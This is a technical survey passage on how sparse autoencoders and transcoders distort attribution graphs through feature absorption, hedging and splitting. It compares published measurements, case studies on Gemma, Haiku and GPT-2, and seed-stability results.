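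Chanin and colleagues measured SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents, mostly on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and checked the results on Llama 3.2 1B. Hedging degree rose steeply as dictionaries got narrower, especially at 4,096 latents or fewer, and no SAE reached zero, even at the largest width. Layer made little difference. A very low L0 seemed to increase hedging in BatchTopK SAEs, but much less than a narrow width did. BatchTopK SAEs also had more hedging than SAEs with an L1 penalty, possibly because the penalty discourages mixing between positively correlated features.

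The width trend is stronger evidence than the fact that no SAE reached zero. Language-model activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and both the new latents and any random drift in the old ones probably favour those directions. A baseline of completely random directions could therefore give a positive score even without hedging. The score also grows with the number of latents added, up to about 250, so its absolute value means little. It can be used to compare how much dictionaries hedge, but not to estimate how large the false edges are.

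In a case study of hedging, researchers added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents. After training, the new latent fired on style sheets (CSS files, which control how a web page looks) in the HTML of web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute that states what kind of file a page is linking to. "Rel" often appears in links to style sheets, but it also appears in links to icons and other files. So before the extension, the "rel" latent wrote some of the style-sheet direction whenever it fired. In a graph for a page that links only to an icon, this could create a small false edge from "rel" to a later latent about style sheets, like the edge from snow to "ski resort".

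### When L0 is too low

Hedging degree detects features that have no latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied the other cause of hedging, in which the features have latents but too few are allowed to fire at once. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at many values of L0. For each SAE, they calculated the decoder similarity described earlier, averaged over all pairs of latents.

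In both models, the similarity jumped when L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs also did best near this L0 on a set of more than 100 classification tasks in which a classifier could use only a few latents. In a second experiment on Gemma's layer 12, the similarity was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU SAEs. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, including the one with the "short" latent, so the researchers conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

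This seems to conflict with the small effect of L0 on hedging degree, but the two measures probably detect different things. If a latent mixes in a feature because too few latents are allowed to fire at once, adding 64 more latents doesn't raise that limit, so the mixing may remain and hedging degree would not detect it.

However, the similarity measure can't distinguish hedging from absorption. An absorbing child's decoder contains the parent's direction, which also makes the decoders more alike. Some of the rise at low L0 could therefore come from absorption, which SAEBench also found to be worse at low L0. The distinction hardly matters for choosing a dictionary, since a higher L0 is better under either explanation, but it does matter for predicting which kind of wrong edge will occur.

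The right L0 is also hard to determine. In one layer of Gemma, the similarity was almost flat over a wide range above the jump, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to become cleaner and others more mixed, so a single setting may be too high for some latents and too low for others. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise between their tests, partly because sparser latents are often easier to interpret. All these numbers are for SAEs on the residual stream. The output of one MLP probably contains fewer features than the stream, so the best L0 for a transcoder may be lower.

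### Absorption scores for transcoders

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) seem to have published the only absorption scores for transcoders, in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*. They trained SAEs on the outputs of MLPs, along with ordinary transcoders and "skip transcoders", which add a linear map from the MLP's input to its predicted output. They ran the SAEBench absorption test on all three. The table gives the average score across layers on a scale from 0 to 100, with the lowest and highest layer scores in brackets. Higher scores mean more absorption.

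| Model | Layers tested | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 6 | 32 (8–96) | 49 (16–83) | 41 (31–60) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 45 (0–83) | not tested | 46 (5–75) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4 | 30 (24–36) | not tested | 31 (19–53) |

Skip transcoders and SAEs have almost the same average score in the two larger models, but the scores for individual layers are erratic. In Llama's first layer the SAE scored 81 and the skip transcoder 5, while in layer 14 the SAE scored 0.1 and the skip transcoder 52. Most scores also have a spread of ten to thirty points, which is probably the variation between letters. Paulo and colleagues call the results noisy and conclude that transcoders can have as much absorption as SAEs. They had expected this, because changing what a dictionary predicts doesn't remove the pressure for sparsity.

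The scores are reasonable evidence that transcoders show some absorption, but weak evidence of how much. Paulo and colleagues don't explain how they adapted a test designed for one space of activations to a dictionary that reads from one space and writes to another. They also tested ordinary transcoders (the PLTs described earlier) only on Pythia 160M. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption scores behaved differently in this model, and suggest that such a small model may not represent spelling well. The comparison doesn't include cross-layer transcoders.

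*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* also reports an "absorption" score for transcoders, which is the fraction of a latent's firings on which a matching MLP neuron is also active. A footnote in the paper distinguishes this from feature absorption, in which a latent fails to fire when it should. A transcoder latent that never fired on "short" could therefore still get a perfect score.

### Why the SAE fingerprint doesn't carry over

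In the fully absorbed SAE derived earlier, each latent's encoder and decoder have a cosine similarity of 0.71. They would match exactly in an ideal SAE, and hedging does not make them differ.

This trace is not useful in a transcoder, because the encoder's directions are in the MLP's input space and the decoder's are in its output space. The same concept can have unrelated directions in those two spaces, so even an ideal latent may have a similarity near zero between its encoder and decoder directions.

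Comparing two latents within the same space would avoid this problem. Let p and c again be the letter and word directions in the MLP's input, and p′ and c′ those in its output. In the absorbed pair, the encoders p − c and c have a similarity of −0.71, and the decoders p′ and c′ + p′ have a similarity of +0.71. Both values would be zero for an ideal pair. Hedging would usually give the two similarities the same sign.

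This comparison should also be more sensitive. In the earlier example with a strong word direction, the child's decoder is 0.2p′ + 0.98c′, close to the proportions of the real "short" latent. If the word is just as strong in the MLP's input, the parent's encoder needs only about −0.2 of c to stay inactive. In an SAE with these proportions, each encoder would have a similarity of 0.98 with its own decoder, and the small difference from 1 is easy to overlook. The similarity would be −0.2 between the two latents' encoders and +0.2 between their decoders, about ten times the size expected from random directions.

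That was derived mathematically, and nobody appears to have tested it on a trained transcoder. It would certainly give false alarms, because an MLP can itself map different inputs to the same output. Latents for Monday and Tuesday might have opposed encoders and similar decoders because the MLP writes "weekday" for both. An analyst would still have to remove the suspected source and see how the model responds.

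Adapting the first-letter test to a transcoder also takes more than adding a second probe. One could train one probe on the MLP's input and another on its output, then look for words where both probes identify the first letter but the main latent for that letter does not activate. But letter information can bypass an MLP through the residual stream. If the MLP does not use or write that information, the transcoder does not need a letter latent, so the lack of one is not a fault. Even if the MLP does write the letter, removing a latent may barely change the model's answer, because the residual stream still carries the original copy. The test would therefore have to measure how removing the latent affects the MLP's output or a later latent that reads that output.

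Hedging degree is easier to transfer to transcoders because it compares decoders only with other decoders. One could add 64 latents to a transcoder, continue training, and apply the same formula to the output space. For a CLT, one could apply the formula separately to each layer the latents write to. No one seems to have published such a measurement for either kind of transcoder.

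## Signs of the two faults in published attribution graphs

Researchers who trace circuits rarely test their dictionaries for absorption or hedging, but they do describe oddities in their graphs and check the graphs by intervening on the model. These observations cover transcoders and actual edges, which the SAE measurements don't. However, an oddity usually has several possible causes.

### Twelve prompts that end in "during"

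Ameisen and colleagues traced circuits in the 18-layer research model and in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. Their graphs often contain "say X" latents, which raise the probability of a particular word. To test how general these latents are, they wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". They found no latent that fired on all twelve, only latents that fired on some of them. Latents also appeared to become less general as the CLT grew.

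This is good evidence of feature splitting. If the model has a single "say during" feature, its edge to the output is duplicated, starting from different latents in different graphs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses the same method for a series of case studies on Haiku. It warns that searching for mechanisms shared across prompts gives only a lower bound, because two different latents may belong to the same mechanism.

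The test is much weaker evidence of absorption, which Ameisen and colleagues mention only as a related problem. Absorption would require a general "say during" latent with gaps, with a specific latent in each gap writing what the general one would have written. Suppose the broadest latent fired on nine of the twelve prompts. Under absorption, its encoder should have a negative component along whatever distinguishes the other three. Under plain splitting, several narrow latents would divide the contexts between them, and there would be no general latent. No latent would fire on all twelve prompts in either case.

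Size may not be the only reason that latents became narrower in the larger CLTs. For Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues raised the sparsity penalty as they enlarged the CLT, because L0 would otherwise have risen, and a stronger penalty favours absorption at any width.

In a joint review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that when a model has to find a rhyme for "bent", some latents promote words with the "-ent" rhyme, but others promote words that end in "-nt", "-en" or "-es". The reviewers say it is not yet clear whether the model combines several rough rules or the transcoder has split one rule into pieces.

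### What the graph scores measure

A smaller CLT might have more general latents, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that it would also capture less of the computation. They measure how much a CLT captures with two scores. The replacement score is the fraction of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score is the average fraction of each node's input that comes from nodes other than error nodes, with more weight given to influential nodes. If latents explain 80% of the input at each of three successive steps, completeness is 0.8, but replacement is only 0.8³, or about 0.51.

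On the 18-layer model, the researchers compared dictionaries with between 300,000 and 10 million latents. The completeness and replacement scores both rose with dictionary size, steeply at first and then more slowly. In one example graph made with the largest CLT, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61.

Small dictionaries therefore leave more influence to error nodes. Hedging would be consistent with this trend, since it begins with true features that have no latent, but a small dictionary with perfectly clean latents would show it too. Its error nodes would carry slightly more influence than those of a hedged one, as in the snow and skiing example. The scores show that small dictionaries lack features, but not that the remaining latents contain pieces of the missing features. Showing that would require following a latent and a target across many prompts and looking for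 the cancelling error edges that hedging should produce.

Some error nodes have little to do with the CLT's width. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku to write malware, using scrambled spelling and capitalization in the request, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace the source of the refusal. The CLT had probably seen too little text of this kind, and extra latents alone might not have helped.

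Pruning affects the scores too, because a pruned node counts as an error. On one acronym prompt, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with the 55 nodes left at the default setting. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the graphs were pruned in the same way.

Absorption leaves the totals unchanged, so the scores can't be used to detect it. An analyst who chose the CLT with the highest scores would choose the largest one, whose "say during" latents seem to be the narrowest.

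### Silent latents and contrasting prompts

A latent that doesn't fire can be important to an explanation. When a user asks Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologises and says it can't find such a person. Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" latents behind this response. Latents that fire on almost any conversation between a user and the assistant activate this group, so declining seems to be the default. Latents for unfamiliar names activate it further.

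The "can't answer" latents are inactive or only weakly active when the question is about Michael Jordan, and a standard graph doesn't show why. The researchers identified these latents on the Batkin prompt and then traced their inputs on the Jordan prompt, which revealed negative edges from latents for known people and known answers. When they activated the "known answer" latents on the Batkin prompt, Haiku named a sport, apparently at random. However, activating the "unknown name" latents on the Jordan prompt was not enough to make the model decline. Most interventions also had to be very strong, and the researchers conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism.

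The same method could find an absorbed parent. In the spelling example, an analyst could compare "snake", where the "starts with S" latent fires, with "short", where it doesn't. Adding the inactive latent as a target in the graph for "short" would reveal an edge of +1 from the letter source and one of −1 from the word source.

Absorption would look much like the inhibition in the "can't answer" circuit, so the choice of prompts matters. Haiku's behaviour differs between the Batkin and Jordan prompts, which suggests that the model's state differs too. To find absorption, an analyst needs prompts that keep the parent feature and the behaviour the same while only the latent changes. But many latents will differ between "snake" and "short" simply because the words differ. The analyst could narrow the list to silent latents with a large virtual weight to the target, or use a linear probe to confirm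 that the feature is present, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, suggests.

Either way, the analyst has to suspect a particular concept first. Ameisen and colleagues note that this gives up a main advantage of attribution graphs, that one can explore them without a hypothesis. Even with a concept in mind, the analyst can't always tell why a latent is absent. When Haiku writes rhyming poems, latents for a planned rhyme word can fire before the line begins, but Lindsey and colleagues found such latents in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that the model may not always plan, or that the CLT may have no latent for some of the words.

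A probe can also be the target of a graph. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye et al., 2026) used CLTs to trace which latents contribute to probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Targeting a probe gives the true feature its own node, whether or not the dictionary has a latent for it. If a "short" latent had absorbed "starts with S", a graph for a letter probe would have an edge from that latent, which the analyst could compare with the edges on other S words.

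Palit and colleagues found that their graphs shared a core of latents across prompts but differed outside it. The shared core suggests that these broad concepts are not completely split. The latents outside the core could be split or absorbing, or they could just reflect each prompt's topic.

### Which wrong edges a perturbation test would catch

In most of their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues perturb a whole supernode rather than one latent at a time, often by reversing the sign of its activations. They then check whether other supernodes and the output change in the expected direction. They typically try several ranges of layers and keep the one with the largest effect. They describe this validation as very coarse.

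Haiku normally answers 95 for 36 + 59. Suppressing the latents for a number ending in 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the final digits had been 9 and 9. If suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 worked the same way, the answer would be 92, as if the final digits had been 6 and 6, but it was 91. Both results fit the claim that these latents affect the last digit, but only the first fits the more exact claim that suppressing one final digit makes the model use the other twice. A test that checks only whether the last digit changes would miss this difference.

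The table below applies three kinds of test to the wrong edges derived earlier.

| Wrong edge | Suppress the latent where the edge starts | Suppress a supernode that contains it | Suppress an earlier source and let later MLPs respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption: "short" has the letter feature's edge | Passes, because "short" does write the letter direction | Passes; a silent parent in the group adds nothing | Caught: removing the letter source has an effect that the graph doesn't predict |
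| Hedging: "snow" has an edge to "ski resort" | Passes, because "snow" does write some of the skiing direction | Passes, with a larger effect if several latents share the blend | Caught: removing the snow source lacks the effect that the graph predicts |
| Splitting: one mechanism has different latents on different prompts | Passes on each prompt | Passes on each prompt | Passes on each prompt |

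Case studies mostly rely on the first two tests, and neither detects any of the faults in the table. To catch absorption, researchers also have to look for effects where the graph shows no influence, and they would have little reason to do that if they were only testing the paths in their diagram.

In the systematic comparison mentioned earlier, which gave a rank correlation of 0.72, Ameisen and colleagues plotted the results for three prompts and found relatively few pairs of latents with little influence in the graph but a large effect in the model. This is moderate evidence that missing paths are not everywhere. However, the test held the MLP outputs fixed in the source's layer and the next two, so an absorbed pair in those layers could not have reacted.

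Detecting duplicates across prompts would require moving latents from one prompt to another. Lindsey and colleagues did something similar with Haiku, using a prompt that asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California latents from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The same kind of swap could test the "say during" latents. If a latent from one prompt can replace a different latent on another without changing the rest of the computation, the two probably belong to one mechanism.

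Ameisen and colleagues also compared the whole local replacement model with the original. They perturbed both in the same way, allowed inactive latents to start firing, and measured how similar the resulting changes were in later layers. One layer after the perturbation, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, where an error of zero means a perfect match. The agreement got much worse over further layers. The changes diverged more in size than in direction, perhaps because the replacement model freezes the normalisation steps.

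Absorption should contribute to this mismatch because an absorbed transcoder responds to the wrong inputs, but hedging, memorisation and ordinary reconstruction error should contribute too. The effect of dictionary size is more informative. Larger CLTs reconstructed the activations better, but their responses to perturbation were slightly less faithful in direction and considerably less faithful in magnitude. If missing features were the main problem, larger dictionaries should have improved faithfulness. The result fits faults that get worse as the dictionary grows, such as absorption or the lookup tables in the toy experiments, but the change in direction was small and the change in magnitude may come from normalisation.

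Hanna and Ameisen used a more specific test of indirect paths in the Qwen-3 models. Before a phrase such as "an accountant", latents for "accountant" fire and help the model choose "an" over "a". Strengthening these latents to five times their usual activation made the model much better at choosing "an" where it had failed before. When the researchers held all other latents fixed, leaving only direct effects, the benefit largely disappeared. This supports the graph's indirect path, in which the effect passes through other latents. Testing a single direct edge could not provide that support. The result doesn't show whether the labels on those latents are complete.

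### A known mechanism in GPT-2

A circuit that researchers already understand gives a better standard of comparison. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, used such a circuit in GPT-2 Small. On a prompt like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model tends to complete the date with a year later than 1711. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had shown in 2023 that a set of MLP neurons together promote later years and suppress earlier ones.

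Goodfire trained a CLT with 49,152 latents per layer and an L0 of 79. From the graph for the 1711 prompt, the researchers selected the latents with the strongest edges to the ten likeliest outputs. They then changed the input year across about 100 prompts and calculated how much each latent promoted every possible answer. Some of the results were:

| When the latent affects the answer | What it promotes |
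|---|---|
| For most input years | Large numbers, especially above 60, even when the input year is 90 |
| Only for input years from 6 to 14 | Numbers from about 10 to 30 |
| Only for input year 11 | Numbers around 11 |
| Only for input years below 27 | Small numbers, which is often wrong for this task |
| For odd input years | Even numbers |

Several of these latents are much narrower than the neurons. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues think this probably results from how sparsity encourages transcoders to represent a computation.

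Some narrowness is unavoidable, though, because a latent always writes the same vector, scaled by its activation. The input year can change how strongly the latent promotes certain answers, but not which answers it promotes. No single latent can therefore compute "greater than", so even an ideal dictionary would need several latents with different cut-offs.

Ameisen and colleagues make a related argument about addition. Before its activation function, a latent adds up separate contributions from the two numbers. If h(a, b) is that sum, then

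h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

If its threshold is zero, a latent that fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. It can't detect "the sum is 5" in one step, so the CLT first needs latents for particular combinations of digits. A narrow latent in a graph may therefore be a necessary intermediate step rather than a fault.

Still, a latent for the single input year 11 is more specific than this argument requires. Calling it absorption would require finding a more general latent that fires on neighbouring years but not on 11. Goodfire's selection could not have included such a latent, because it took only latents active on the 1711 prompt. A simple test would be to repeat the selection with 1712 or 1742 and look for latents that don't fire on 11. Goodfire suggests that combining several prompts might remove some distracting latents and give a cleaner circuit.

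The labels were also unreliable. The latent that affected the answer only for input year 11 fired in ordinary text before many numbers below 30. From its top examples, the first latent in the table seemed to respond to the largest year in a sequence, but on the task it promoted large numbers almost regardless of the input. The researchers are unsure why, but they note that their calculation treats each latent in isolation and that nobody had validated it for CLTs. Blended latents could also produce such mismatches, but so could a label that is too broad.

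The most puzzling latent is the one for even numbers, which in ordinary text fires before the second half of a contrasting pair, as in "pros and cons". Goodfire interprets it as an abstract feature for opposites, which would be a remarkable generalisation. It might instead be a mixture of two features, and its top examples can't show which interpretation is right.

### Duplicates and blends in recent graphs

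Tracing papers from 2026 report duplicated latents more often than absorbed or hedged ones, perhaps because duplicates are visible in a single graph. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* used per-layer transcoders (PLTs) on Gemma 3 4B and found many nearly identical visual latents firing in the same graphs. The paper takes this as a sign that cross-layer transcoders might be needed. PLTs repeat information across layers, so the duplicates may come more from amplification than from splitting.

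Splitting seems to be rarer where researchers can compare latents with neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found only occasional cases in Gemma Scope transcoders where several latents corresponded to one neuron. In one case, two latents had encoders about equally close to the same neuron and responded at slightly different levels. In a graph, the neuron's edge would start at either or both latents. The comparison covers only latents that resemble neurons, so it leaves out true features that the model spreads over many neurons.

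At the other extreme, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied how a model detects that researchers have added a concept to its activations. Part of the evidence came from hundreds of thousands of transcoder latents, and no small subset was necessary or sufficient. Removing them progressively lowered the model's accuracy at naming the added concept from 57.7% to 38.3%. The model may use a redundant representation, or the dictionary may have split one general signal by concept, which would also make the signal look redundant. The removals don't distinguish between these explanations.

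Methods that combine graphs have the same problem. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) scores latents on several phrasings of the same fact. Its "breadth" score averages the square roots of a latent's scores and squares the result, so it favours latents that recur. With four phrasings, a latent that scores 1 on all of them has a breadth of 1. If a different latent handles each phrasing, each scores 1 on its own phrasing and 0 on the others, which gives it a breadth of (1/4)², or about 0.06. The latents of a split mechanism would therefore rank far below a single latent that does the same work.

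Clear reports of hedging are harder to find. Ameisen and colleagues included some mixed latents in their Michael Jordan graph, including one that fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name. An edge from that latent is easy to misread, but hedging mixes features that tend to occur together or to avoid each other, and these two have no obvious reason to do either. The mixture may have another cause, such as the model storing its features in overlapping directions.

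## The same behaviour traced with different dictionaries

If two dictionaries trained on the same model give different edges for the same prompt, at least some of those edges come from the dictionaries rather than the model. Agreement between dictionaries proves less, because two dictionaries trained under the same sparsity pressure could both absorb "starts with S" into "short", and their graphs would then share the same wrong edge. Addition may be an example of a shared bias. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence from Kantamneni and colleagues that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs for addition, however, show lookup-table latents for particular combinations of inputs. Comparing two transcoders might not reveal this mismatch, because both could break the helix into similar pieces.

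### Latents that appear in only one training run

*Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) summarizes a finding by Paulo and Belrose (2026) that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds can learn different sets of latents. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. If the latents were simply the model's true features, changing the seed should hardly affect them.

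The stability of the latents depends heavily on the activation function. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found almost no unstable latents in SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty, but at a similar sparsity those SAEs explained much less of the variance than TopK SAEs, which keep only the k latents with the highest pre-activations. JumpReLU SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs, and longer training did not remove the instability.

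Latents that recur across seeds can still be affected by absorption. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss under an L1 penalty, so an L1 SAE could absorb the same features in every run. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and Flint, 2026) used six statistics of a single run to predict which latents in TopK SAEs would recur. Crowding was the best single predictor, and latents with many close neighbours were more likely to recur than isolated ones. Absorption creates close neighbours, because every child latent that absorbs a parent feature includes the parent's direction in its decoder. If the parent and child directions have equal strength, two such children have decoders with a cosine similarity of 0.5. Some stable latents may therefore be children that have absorbed a parent, though this is an inference from the geometry.

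### How close latents are to the cutoff

Karl Li's *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* extends the question from latents to edges. Li used pairs of SAEs on the residual stream, one at a given layer and one at the next, in Pythia models with 70 or 160 million parameters. The model's own layer stays in place between the two SAEs, and the graph at one token is the matrix

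W = E J D

where D holds the decoder vectors of the earlier SAE, J is the Jacobian of the model's layer, and E holds the encoder vectors of the later SAE. Each entry is a virtual weight. The matrix leaves out the source's activation, which an edge in an attribution graph would include.

In a TopK SAE, a latent's margin (its distance from switching on or off) has an exact definition. For an active latent, it is the latent's pre-activation minus the highest one among the silent latents. For a silent latent, it is its pre-activation minus the lowest one among the active latents, which makes it negative. (If the value to be subtracted is below zero, zero replaces it.) In this invented example, k is 2, and an intervention raises the pre-activation of latent C by 0.15:

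| Latent | Pre-activation | Margin | Activation before | Activation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| C | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0 | 1.05 |
| D | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |

After a small push, C is active instead of B. A standard graph predicts no change in either latent, because it holds the set of active latents fixed and the push did not change B's pre-activation.

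On five public pairs of TopK SAEs, setting one active latent to zero changed which latents were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. When that happened, the latents that switched on or off accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in activations. On the main pair, the standard graph's prediction of that change had a median relative error of 0.739. Li's "margin graph", which adds the predicted changes to every pre-activation and then selects the top k again, reduced the error to 0.121.

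However, much of this switching seems to happen in the dictionary, not the model. The change in the switched latents' output was 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the change in the model's own activations, and an opposite change in the SAE's reconstruction error cancelled the excess. Li also put the predicted activations back into the model, keeping the old reconstruction error, to test how well they predicted its choice between singular and plural verbs. The margin graph's average error was 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change at all. This test covers only one task and one pair of SAEs, but it shows that a latent can enter or leave a graph without a comparable change in the model.

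The effect depends on the activation function. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, latents that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the squared change, because a ReLU activation rises smoothly from zero. A JumpReLU activation jumps when it crosses its threshold, so the CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues, which use JumpReLU, could have a similar problem. Li measured only TopK and ReLU.

### Rebuilding one seed's graph from another's

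To compare graphs across seeds, Li trained SAEs at layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, each with 16,384 latents and 32 active at a time. Six of the eight runs had different starting weights. The other two shared their starting weights but saw the training data in a different order.

Since latents from two runs rarely match one to one, Li approximated each encoder and decoder vector of run A by a combination of up to 32 vectors from run B, with no negative weights. If matrices M and N hold those weights, then D_A ≈ D_B M and E_A ≈ N E_B. When both are exact, substituting them into the formula for run A's graph gives

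W_A = N W_B M

The core of Li's theorem on transfer is that one run's graph can be calculated exactly from the other's at every token, even if the two dictionaries have different widths.

An attribution graph keeps only the active latents, though, so the calculation stays exact if the combinations for A's active latents use only latents that are active in B. If they also use inactive latents, B's graph lacks the rows or columns for those latents, and their contribution is lost.

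Li scored each rebuilt graph as one minus its squared error divided by the squared size of A's graph. A perfect copy scores 1 and an empty graph scores 0. The averages over 1,024 tokens from text held out of training were:

| Part of A's graph | Rebuilt from | Different seeds | Different data order only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole graph | One matching latent in B for each in A | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Whole graph | Combinations of B's latents | 0.57 | 0.64 |
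| Active latents only | Combinations of all B's latents | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Active latents only | Combinations of B's active latents | 0.47 | 0.51 |

When Li rotated B's vectors at random, the score for the whole graph fell to 0.13, so the flexibility of the combinations alone does not explain the original score.

The two runs contain much the same connections but divide them differently among latents. About half of A's graph can't be recovered from the part of B's graph that an analyst would see. Changing only the order of the data has nearly the same effect as changing the seed.

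Most of the missing part lies on latents near the cutoff. Restoring the tenth of B's silent latents with the smallest margins recovered 73% of the drop from 0.85 to 0.47, while restoring a random tenth recovered 11%. A tenth of the silent latents is about 1,600, or fifty times the number of active ones, so these latents are near the cutoff only relative to the other silent ones.

Encoders were much harder to match than decoders. Li's procedure failed to fit 76% of the later SAE's encoder vectors to within its tolerance, but only 29% of the earlier SAE's decoder vectors. This is consistent with the earlier argument that training restricts what a latent writes more tightly than what it reads. It also suggests that a latent's incoming edges depend more on the dictionary than its outgoing edges do.

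The drop may be smaller in the graphs that analysts read. Li's score gives a latent that barely crosses the cutoff the same weight as the strongest one. In the public SAEs, the cutoff was only 6% to 15% of the highest pre-activation, so many edges from borderline latents would be weak, and pruning might remove them. Li's SAEs also had about 200 million training examples, compared with 8.2 billion tokens for most of the public ones. The share of latents with a close match in another seed had reached about 20% and was still rising when training ended.

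### Could absorption cause the drop?

Absorption also changes which latents are active, so it could produce the same pattern. Suppose that run A has clean latents for "starts with S" and "short" in its later SAE, while run B has absorbed the letter feature into "short". In the earlier SAE, both runs have a latent L that writes the letter direction p and a latent W that writes the word direction c, and the model's layer passes both directions on unchanged. The virtual weights are:

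| Later latent | Encoder | From L | From W | On the word "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "starts with S" | p | 1 | 0 | active |
| A: "short" | c | 0 | 1 | active |
| B: "starts with S" | p − c | 1 | −1 | silent |
| B: "short" | c | 0 | 1 | active |

The encoder of A's letter latent is the sum of B's two encoders, (p − c) + c, so adding B's two rows rebuilds A's first row exactly, and the score is 1. But B's letter latent is inactive on "short", so a graph of active latents omits its row. The rebuilt first row becomes (0, 1) instead of (1, 0), and the score falls to 0.

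Absorption in one of the two runs would give a high score with all latents and a low score with only the active ones. This is an inference, because Li did not sort the lost latents by cause. Near ties at the cutoff would have a similar effect, as would feature splitting if each seed split a feature differently.

Two of Li's results limit what absorption could explain. First, the loss is concentrated near the cutoff. In a fully absorbed ReLU SAE, the silent parent's pre-activation is zero, which could be far below the cutoff of a TopK SAE. But TopK training only needs to keep the parent below the cutoff, so an absorbed parent could still be just under it. Second, when an active latent's decoder had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with that of a latent in the other run, the matching latent was active on the same token 84% of the time. Absorption that differs between seeds would fall in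 the remaining 16%, along with any near ties.

Hedging seems less likely to be the main cause. If run A hedges and run B has a separate skiing latent, A's snow decoder equals B's snow decoder plus 0.2 of B's skiing decoder. On a text about snow alone, B's skiing latent is inactive, so A's false edge of 0.2 to "ski resort" can't be rebuilt. But the score uses squares, so losing this edge affects it only 4% as much as losing an edge of 1. There is also no particular reason to expect B's skiing latent to be close to the cutoff.

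One could test for absorption by comparing each lost latent with the latents active on the same token and looking for the opposed encoders and similar decoders described earlier. But this would find only absorption that differs between runs.

### Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders

Comparisons between CLTs and PLTs are closer to real circuit tracing. Lindsey and colleagues trained both on GPT-2 with about the same number of parameters, so the PLTs had 131,072 latents and the CLTs had 32,768. CLTs generally had higher replacement scores on 260 prompts, though the PLTs were not dramatically worse. CLTs also did better on Llama 3.2 1B. But a higher score doesn't mean the influence passes through the right latents.

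Some differences between the two kinds of graph are harmless. For example, a CLT can merge repetition across layers. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, give this repetition as one reason transcoder graphs grow to hundreds of nodes. The harder problem is distinguishing this merging from the skipped steps in the XOR experiment.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* looked for signs of skipped steps in real models. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a PLT on GPT-2 Small with 10,000 latents per layer, 100 million tokens and an average L0 of about 12 to 15 per layer. They trained the PLT's layers jointly, like the CLT's, so that the training procedure would not explain any difference between the two. The CLT's L0 was often more than three times as high in the first layer as in later ones, while the PLT's was similar in every layer.

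This comparison is well matched. Both dictionaries were given the same activations, so the structure of the activations can't be the only cause of the difference. Absorption and hedging alone don't explain it either, because a PLT is subject to both, so the CLT's extra decoders must play a part. But a faithful CLT could show the same pattern. Suppose ten features persist through every layer and each layer also computes four new ones for its own use. A PLT needs 14 active latents in every layer, while a CLT needs 14 in the first layer and only four in each later one. That is a ratio of 3.5 in the later layers, even though the CLT skips no step. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that a feature persisting across layers can look identical to a shortcut past them.

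They then compared edges in Gemma 2 2B, using an existing CLT and the Gemma Scope PLTs. A third of the prompts were memorised texts such as software licences, a third were written by hand, and the rest were sentences from the internet. An online write-up gives 60 prompts in the text but 45 in the figure caption, so it is unclear how many the plot covers. For each graph, the researchers calculated the fraction of the total positive edge weight that came from latents up to a given layer. This fraction grew roughly in proportion to depth with the PLTs, whereas nearly all of the weight came from layers 0 and 1 with the CLT.

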